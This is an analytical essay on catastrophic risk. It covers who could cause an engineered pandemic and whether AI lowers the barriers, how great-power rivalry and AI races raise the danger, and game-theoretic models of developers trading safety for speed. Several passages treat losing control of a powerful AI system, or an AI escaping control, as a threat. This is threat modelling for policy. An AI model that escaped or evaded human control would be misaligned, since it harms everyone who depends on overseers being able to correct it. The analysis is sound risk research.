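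Scientists often find it reassuring that life science research has rarely been misused. Most of the Swiss life scientists consulted for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that the 2001 anthrax letters were the only large case, although many of the necessary tools had been available for years. This is a fair inference about ordinary attacks but a much weaker one about pandemics, because a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and we would expect a long run of quiet years even if the yearly risk were, say, 1 per cent.

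### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

The risk-chain model described earlier, in which an attacker must succeed at every step, can be used to compare weak and strong actors without a long record of attacks. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) works out who is likely to complete the chain by assuming that actors' power follows a power law, like the sizes of cities, with many weak actors and a few enormously strong ones. It also assumes that the chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is low for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

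In a hypothetical example, one state has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at each step, while each of 10,000 individuals has a 0.2 probability. If everyone tries once, the expected number of actors in each group who complete every step is N × p^k, where N is the number of actors in the group, p is the probability of success at each step, and k is the number of steps.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, one state | Expected successes, 10,000 individuals |
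|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 80 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.026 |

At three steps, the individuals together produce more than a hundred times as many successes as the state. At eight steps, the state is about 17 times as likely to be the source as all the individuals combined. The state becomes the more likely source between six and seven steps. Each extra step multiplies the number of individuals needed to match the state by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), from about 91 at three steps to about 168,000 at eight.

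Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern with their more realistic distributions. If a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would be the likely perpetrator, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But if technology removes some of the steps required, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

The chain in *Who Should We Fear More* starts with an actor who already intends to cause harm, as the abstract states, so it is of limited use for judging real states. If the state in the example had only a 1 in 100 chance of ever trying, its expected successes at eight steps would fall to 0.0043, well below the individuals' 0.026. The individuals might also be unwilling. Governments generally don't want a pandemic that would reach their own people, so any claim that states are the main source of deliberate attacks depends on how much less willing they are than everyone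 else, and nobody has measured that.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposing view that enough people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could, so most of the risk comes from poorly resourced actors who may later gain access to the technology. It acknowledges that bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective, but attributes this mainly to the limits of technology. This view is hard to reconcile with the search described earlier, which found no group with both the wish and the means to destroy humanity. However, a group might want a catastrophe short of extinction, and the people who would want one might not show themselves until it became feasible.

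### Montague's hardest step

The example treats every step as equally difficult, which is unlikely to be true of real chains. Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds. Montague builds on this and argues that finding out how a new organism would behave outside the laboratory is vastly harder than any other step.

Montague argues that a pathogen's spread depends mostly on its surroundings, including the immune systems and habits of the people exposed to it, so nobody can predict it from the genes alone. Predicting it requires repeated testing, which is slow and expensive, and any change to the design may make earlier results useless. Montague therefore concludes that only a well-resourced actor deliberately trying to do harm could produce a new pathogen with catastrophic effects. Poor actors would lack the means, and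 well-meaning scientists would not go through so many rounds of testing by accident.

Suppose one such barrier in the three-step chain cuts an individual's chance at that step from one in five to one in a million, while the state's chance is one in two. The individuals' expected successes then drop from 80 to 0.0004, while the state's drop only from 0.73 to about 0.4.

Montague presents this as a rebuttal of Sandberg and Nelson, but says they concluded that weak actors pose most of the danger, when they concluded nearly the opposite. They and Montague disagree about the future. Sandberg and Nelson allow that weak actors could come to pose more danger than strong ones as the chain of steps gets shorter, while Montague thinks the hardest step will remain.

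Montague's argument does not single out a few powerful states either, because Montague thinks that states mostly avoid biological weapons when they have easier ways to make war. The actors to worry about would be ideologically motivated organisations, large enough to pay for the testing and small enough to escape notice. Montague's examples are Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshpuram commune in Oregon, whose members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in 1984 and made about 750 people ill. Neither group came close to causing a pandemic, so the examples are better evidence that such groups can have the motive than that they could pass Montague's test.

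Montague says the model is theoretical because data are lacking, and offers no measurements to support the estimate that the critical step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones. The argument also covers only new, designed organisms. It excludes accidental escapes of natural pathogens, as well as known diseases, which Montague considers much less dangerous because doctors would recognise them and know how to respond. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of who could engineer a pandemic, but they matter a great deal to the wider question of who could start one.

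Montague proposes that intelligence agencies look for the large programmes that such testing requires. Biopreparat casts doubt on this approach, because Western governments underestimated it until defectors described it, even though it was about as large as a programme could be.

### Does AI lower the barriers?

People have predicted for over twenty years that biology would soon be easy enough for amateurs. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, lists among the field's "myths" the idea that do-it-yourself biologists would supply terrorists with knowledge and tools. It quotes a 2008 vision of a world where almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. That has not happened, but the equipment has become easier to get. American authorities found suspected illegal laboratories on private premises in Reedley, California, in 2022–23 and in Las Vegas in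 2025.

AI could change this by improving weak actors' chances at several steps at once, since small improvements compound. If it raised the individuals' chance in the eight-step example from 0.2 to 0.3 at every step, their expected number of successes would rise about 26-fold, from 0.026 to 0.66, exceeding the state's. If it helped at only three of the eight steps, the total would rise only to about 0.09. AI's effect therefore depends on whether it helps with practical work as well as with planning and explanation.

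AI models have clearly become more knowledgeable about virology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not found that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

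Evidence from laboratories is less alarming. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that about 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

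That trial does not rule out a fairly large effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. Applied to all eight steps of the invented chain, a factor of 1.4 would raise the individuals' total about fifteenfold, to 0.38, close to the state's 0.43. The real steps of an attack differ from the trial's tasks, so this only illustrates how an effect too small for a trial to detect could still matter. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

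A general chatbot can explain things to a beginner, but a specialised program that designs proteins or genomes is most useful to someone who already has a laboratory and knows how to test the results. In September 2025 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Making and testing them took an expert team. Such advances could strengthen states and large organisations before anyone else, and in its 2025 report the State Department accused China's military of using AI in biological research with possible military uses.

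Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, criticise AI companies for concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" while neglecting states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. A company's safeguards are also of limited use against any of these actors if a similar open-weight model appears a few months later, because users can remove that model's restrictions.

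Montague expects the hardest step to remain hard despite AI, because it requires information about the outside world that computing can't supply. If that is right, better models would help many more people reach that step but not complete it, and the actors most likely to benefit would be those who could already afford the testing. The existing trials can't settle this because they measure whether beginners can do laboratory work, which falls well short of that step.

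## How does rivalry between powerful states raise the danger?

War is the most obvious way rivalry between powerful states could lead to catastrophe, but hostility can also do damage in peacetime through arms races, secrecy, neglect of safety and the loss of cooperation on other dangers.

### War by mistake and war by choice

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The U-2 pilot turned back before the opposing fighters met. *Great power conflict*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recounts the incident and adds that leaders were more likely to see such accidents as hostile when relations were already tense.

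This can happen even if the leaders reason perfectly well. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If relations are good and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm means there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that an attack is under way. If a crisis has raised the daily chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm from the same machine means a chance of about 50 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

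80,000 Hours thinks the next great-power war is more likely to start by a leader's decision than by accident. It draws on the economist Chris Blattman, who gives five reasons why leaders choose wars that badly harm both sides. They may not suffer the harm themselves, or they may want glory or revenge. They may be unsure of a rival's strength and think it is bluffing, or they may misjudge the rival. They may also not trust a rival to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger, which researchers call a commitment problem.

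A commitment problem can cause a war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and one of them is in decline. The declining state would have an even chance of winning a war today but only a 20 per cent chance in ten years, and it would lose 20 from the fighting, win or lose. Fighting now is worth 30 to it on average. Fighting in ten years is worth nothing, so by then it would have to accept even an offer of almost nothing. Both states would do better with a permanent deal that gave the declining state a little over 30, but the rising state can't guarantee that it will honour the deal later. So the declining state is tempted to fight now.

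Nuclear weapons greatly weaken this temptation by making war so destructive. If the damage to the declining state were 60 instead of 20, fighting now would have a negative value. But the temptation could return if the rival's growing power threatened the declining state's nuclear deterrent, which is why some researchers worry so much about AI.

### The security dilemma

States can also end up in an arms race even when none of them wants a war. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps for its own safety, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and the first takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. Sarah Kreps, who discusses the idea in the Perry World House and RAND collection, credits it to the political scientist Robert Jervis. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

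Missile defence, for example, harms nobody by itself, but a state with a good shield could attack first and then block the few missiles its victim had left. According to James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have helped prompt Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to get around it. In January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger shield, the Golden Dome. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes this as part of a wider pattern in which nuclear states respond to rising danger with more deterrence instead of more cooperation.

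During the Cold War, this kind of competition increased the number of nuclear warheads in the world from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. AI could be even harder to manage, because much of a country's progress is in code and data that outsiders can't see, whereas countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite.

### Secrecy, haste and lost cooperation

States that can't see what a rival has tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s American analysts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and that its lead was growing. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. 80,000 Hours says the mistake helped drive the early nuclear arms race. When a state reveals only some of its weapons, rivals still have to guess what else it might have. CSIS's *Competition in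 the Shadow of Technology* describes how China and Russia reveal selected advanced weapons to influence how rivals judge their strength.

Secrecy also hides accidents, as it did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. The Soviet Union had kept up its biological weapons programme partly to gain a military advantage. A government that has to conceal a programme can't easily warn the people living near it or let outside experts check its safety.

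Competitors may also neglect safety to save time. Mathematical race models are used to estimate how much safety they would give up, but the most direct evidence comes from AI companies. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection as Kreps, points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage grants that better procedures explain some of the change.

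These are rival companies, so their behaviour doesn't prove that rival governments would do the same. But governments affect the companies' choices through regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that it would cause the United States to fall behind competitors.

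Hostility also spoils cooperation on unrelated problems. In 2022 China walked out of climate talks with the United States in protest at American behaviour over Taiwan. That year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Perry World House partly blames the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up for the failure to extend New START. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement.

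Enemies can still cooperate to some extent. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them. A divided world may also have advantages. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) suggests that countries with different policies are less likely to make the same mistake at once, and that rivalry might speed up defensive technology as well as weapons. Both these benefits and the size of the harm are speculative.

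### AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear command consists of the people, sensors and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. States might add AI to nuclear command because leaders have so little time to decide. Rendall and colleagues think automation would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

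AI might make calmer decisions than frightened people. It might also miss something a person would understand intuitively, or an enemy might manipulate it, and officials who trusted it too much might not notice. Brundage warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in.

Even if neither side automates its launch decisions, AI could interfere with them. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system might disrupt a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). In the earlier alarm example, officials with less time to check other sensors or telephone the other side would rely more on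 what they already believed about their rival.

The American and Chinese governments have taken some first steps. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Xi's summit with Trump in Washington in September 2026 produced no formal agreement on AI, but American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy report in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. Keeping a human involved doesn't help much if that person has four minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation.

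AI could also make nuclear weapons easier to find. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough of a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide this because they are hard to locate. If AI could locate them all by combining data from many sensors, a state might fear losing them in a crisis and be tempted to use them first. The state might also put more weapons on high alert or let junior officers launch them.

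80,000 Hours suggests that biological weapons may one day deter attacks much more cheaply than nuclear weapons. A state that expected AI to make its nuclear weapons useless would then have a reason to develop biological ones, which are harder for others to monitor and could start a pandemic by accident. No state is known to have reasoned this way, but this scenario shows how a race in one technology could increase the danger from the other two.

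### "The Manhattan Trap"

Superintelligence means AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every mental task. Some Americans have called for a national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop superintelligence before China does. This proposal assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions without defending them and use them to argue against the project.

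If both are true, China would regard an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because China keeps up if it can steal the results and has more reason to attack if it can't.

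Suppose the United States avoids a war and is the first to build an AI system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces. It must then control that system. The same power that was supposed to make winning the race valuable would make losing control disastrous. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive lead requires a very sudden jump in ability (rivals could match gradual progress), which leaves little time to develop new safety methods. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

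Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in a trust dilemma.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
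| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if it races. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, so even a weak inspection system might create enough trust.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were 12, racing would always be better and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The choice therefore depends mainly on how a government rates its chances of winning without a war or a loss of control. An overconfident government could race even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, and they acknowledge a similar difficulty. In their example, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its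 own system but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government cares only about its own survival, it builds the system.

Their argument also does not rule out a more modest policy of strong competition with China. Someone who expects AI to bring large but not decisive advantages can support that policy without accepting the assumption that makes the race so dangerous.

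### The three dangers of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing without relying on the same assumptions. They warn that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. Being overtaken seems a weak reason not to race, since a country that stays out is hardly more likely to come first. But they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, so the United States might start a contest it then loses.

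Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war because of the island's chip factories.

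The danger they take most seriously is losing control of a powerful system. Building such a system is quicker without regard for safety, so a race reduces the time, people and money devoted to safety research. Racing also discourages rivals from sharing what they learn. If several developers disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued almost the opposite, that a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and the United States would use its lead to improve safety, which the current administration has shown little interest in doing.

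### Could a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. Faster and more visible progress would shorten this period and give governments a clearer idea of the balance between them. Leaders could also use the AI to simulate crises and learn how a rival might interpret their next move.

Much of this depends on transparency. Kreps assumes a moderate level, with governments able to see, for example, test results and the size of training runs. Yet a race encourages secrecy, and Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't may be at a disadvantage. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to be able to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the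 end of 2027, and progress so far has been closer to that forecast. Faster progress shortens the uncertain period, but it also leaves less time to build the transparency Kreps assumes.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Fearon thinks that even very advanced AI is unlikely to end deterrence. To do so, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed essentially all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Such a strike requires thousands of things to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 separate submarines, launchers and bunkers, with a 99 per cent chance of success against each. Its chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each.

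This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A cyberattack on a shared command network might disable many weapons at once, so it could be more dangerous than a better way of finding submarines. Fearon answers that states can isolate these networks and protect their messages with codes, and that the damage to communications would be temporary. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. I find this a persuasive argument that an attacker could never be confident of success.

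Fearon accepts that a small improvement in first-strike ability could set off another round of arms racing, and that in a crisis each side's fear of the other could cause a war. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that what leaders believe about AI matters as much as what it can do.

Fearon's argument also doesn't support racing. If superintelligence can't deliver a decisive military advantage, states have less reason to attack a country that is building it, but also less reason to build it first. Fearon worries more that AI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that comes from the spread of the technology.

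### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes regulation would help China. Rendall and colleagues add that there is less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if it were racing.

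This evidence covers only China's public actions, which would look much the same if it had a secret programme, at least for a while. Even if there is no such programme, one side's mistaken fear can start a security dilemma, as when American fear of a nonexistent missile gap helped to drive a real missile build-up. If China isn't racing yet, the danger is easier to avoid, but American policy could still persuade Beijing that it has to start.

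### How large is the risk?

80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. It starts from the historical rate of about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the peace since 1945 had only about a 20 per cent chance of lasting this long. The danger may have fallen, or the world may have been lucky. A 2023 estimate in the 80,000 Hours profile adjusts for this and puts the chance of a major great-power war by 2100 at 45 per cent.

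Estimating how often such a war would kill everyone is harder. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to wars since 1816, most of them small and a few enormous. It implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5 per cent over 50 wars. The data leave out civilian deaths and include wars fought with cannons and horses, so the model could easily underestimate the risk. But the estimate also relies on extrapolating to wars more than 100 times deadlier than the Second World War, which killed about 66 million people. 80,000 Hours considers 1.5 per cent too high.

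It also adds up the risk weapon by weapon. It starts with a 0.01 per cent chance that nuclear weapons cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years and attributes half of that, 0.005 per cent, to a major conflict. It then assumes the same 0.005 per cent for each of biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000.

Using both methods, 80,000 Hours estimates a 0.025 to 1 per cent chance of an extinction-level war. It then doubles both ends of the range, guessing that a war that left survivors but permanently worsened the future is about as great a risk. The upper end is 40 times the lower, and the lower end largely repeats one uncertain nuclear estimate five times. The range is too uncertain to treat as a measurement, but it is a reasonable guide to what a careful person might believe.

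A post by poppinfresh estimates the risk at 1 to 2 per cent by 2100, with more than 99 per cent of it coming from weapons that have not yet been invented. If there is a great-power war, the estimated chance that such weapons are invented, used and cause an existential catastrophe ranges from 0.075 per cent, using the lowest figure for each step, to 17.5 per cent, using the highest. 80,000 Hours cites the post and reuses one of its diagrams, so its similar estimate is not independent confirmation.

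Both estimates leave out most of the effects that hostility has without a war. 80,000 Hours says its range covers only direct effects, and poppinfresh considered the effects of tension too uncertain to model. These indirect effects could easily be larger than the direct ones. Suppose that all other existential risks add up to 10 per cent this century, and that hostility raises that total by a tenth because it encourages haste and prevents cooperation. Even without a war, that would add one percentage point, which is 20 times the lower end of the 80,000 Hours range.

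### Does most of the risk come from great powers?

Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* quotes a much stronger claim, that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with "a hot or cold war between great powers". Its notes cite the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

The claim could be true even if rivalry caused only a small part of the risk. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that this century is a hostile one, and that existential risk is 12 per cent in a hostile century and 8 per cent in a friendly one. The total risk is then 10.8 per cent, and 78 per cent of it comes from hostile scenarios. But guaranteeing friendly relations would only reduce the total to 8 per cent, a cut of about a quarter, because most of the risk in a hostile century would exist even if relations were friendly.

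For rivalry to cause most of the risk in this example, a hostile century would have to be at least 2.4 times as dangerous as a friendly one. Nobody has measured this ratio. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom poppinfresh cites, attributed about a tenth of total existential risk to great-power war. That is well short of most of the risk, though a cold war could add more. Founders Pledge says the size of the effects is uncertain, and that in some cases it is unclear whether they are good or bad. It concludes only that competition between the most powerful states is likely one of the biggest drivers of existential risk.

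The ratio probably also differs between technologies. It must be very high for nuclear war, since Britain and France have hundreds of warheads and hardly anyone in Washington worries about them. It is likely to be lower for AI, because companies would still compete and a system could escape human control even if states were on friendly terms. For pandemics it depends on the source. Rivalry can motivate a secret weapons programme like the Soviet one, but a laboratory that studies viruses for medical reasons can have a leak however well states get along.

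## Does adding competitors make a technology race more dangerous?

The payoff table for the trust dilemma above is a very small race model, with two players who can each race or hold back. Theorists build larger models to study how the risk changes with the number of players, the size of the prize and what the players know about each other. Nearly all of these models include a prize for coming first, a choice between speed and safety, and a disaster that would harm the losers as much as the winner.

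Theorists predict what the players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Two companies that both skip their safety tests might each prefer that both run them, but neither gains by being the only one to slow down and run them.

Several models support the intuition that more competitors create more pressure and therefore more danger, but in one of them the danger is greatest with two competitors.

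### "Racing to the Precipice"

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

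A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.

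Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

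s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams reduce safety because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be.

Enmity and the number of teams have the same effect in this formula. If µ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 produce a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and so do four teams with an enmity of 0.5. A few bitter rivals can therefore be as dangerous as a larger number of milder ones.

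The results change if the teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

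When risk-taking matters as much as skill (µ = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two, whatever the teams know. When skill matters much more (µ = 4), five teams are still more dangerous unless each team knows only its own capability. The risk is then slightly lower with five teams, because only the less capable teams take risks and the best of five is likely to be more capable than the best of two. With these numbers, five teams become safer than two in this case once µ passes about 3.8.

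If every team's capability is public, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. With more teams, a close rival is more likely, so the risk always rises.

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing, a result the researchers call surprising. They don't conclude that secrecy is always best, because hiding information can make it harder to build trust. They mainly recommend reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge.

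### Why two might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the fear among some physicists during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In Polborn's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict such a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point it destroys everyone, so the danger depends on the loosest restriction that any player chooses.

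If there is no disaster, the players compete for a prize. A player whose technology has strength x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all players' strengths, each raised to the power α. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. When α is 3, a player twice as strong as its only rival wins about 89 per cent of the time.

The danger depends on the most reckless player, so anyone more careful can take fewer precautions, up to that player's level of recklessness, without adding any risk. All the players therefore end up equally reckless in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, even if some care much less about winning. The player who most wants to win determines the lowest level of recklessness they can all settle on. A single developer would have nobody to beat and would choose a safer level.

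In Polborn's example, the value of winning is a tenth of the loss from a disaster, and the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of restrictions. With an α of 3, the chance of disaster falls from 6.7 per cent with two players to 6.1 per cent with three and about 4.7 per cent with five. As players are added, the main loss from a disaster stays the same, since, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". But slightly looser restrictions do less to improve a player's chance of winning when there are more rivals, so players have less reason to loosen them.

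(The formula in the paper gives 4.5 per cent for five players, but it only rules out slight increases in recklessness. At that level a player would gain by jumping to a risk of around 6 per cent. About 4.7 per cent is the lowest risk at which no jump pays.)

These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because a player with reckless rivals gains nothing by being careful. If an advantage is decisive enough, it is the only equilibrium, even among players who value winning very little. The number of players can also matter much less. If α is 30 instead of 3, the risk is 42 per cent with two players and about 38 per cent with five.

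### One disaster or several?

The two models give different results mainly because they make different assumptions about whose recklessness can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause one, so a team in a crowded field can cut corners and expect that it probably won't matter. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone whether or not it wins.

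The result would reverse if, in Polborn's example, only the winner's technology could cause a disaster. With an α of 3, the equilibrium risk would then rise from 12 per cent with two players to 18 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues' original assumption suits a race that ends as soon as one team builds a superintelligence. Polborn's fits better if several players keep running their own versions of a dangerous technology. But Polborn's assumption also treats the danger as a single unknown fact about the technology. If a certain level is safe for one player, it is safe for all, and five players at that level are no more dangerous than one. This makes sense for the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because it either would or wouldn't, whoever set it off.

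It makes much less sense for laboratory accidents, where each laboratory has its own chance of a leak. If each of two players had a separate 6.7 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 13 per cent. With five players at 4.7 per cent each, it would be about 21 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because players would probably behave differently if the risks were separate, but it shows that a larger group of more careful players can still be more dangerous overall.

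### More companies in the race for AGI

Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), presents a model in which extra competitors do raise the risk of disaster. Companies in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed and less into safety.

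Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies expect to benefit from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a disaster would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

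More resources make AGI arrive sooner regardless of how many companies compete, but their effect on safety depends on that number. If there are few companies, extra resources can make the race safer because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limits on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

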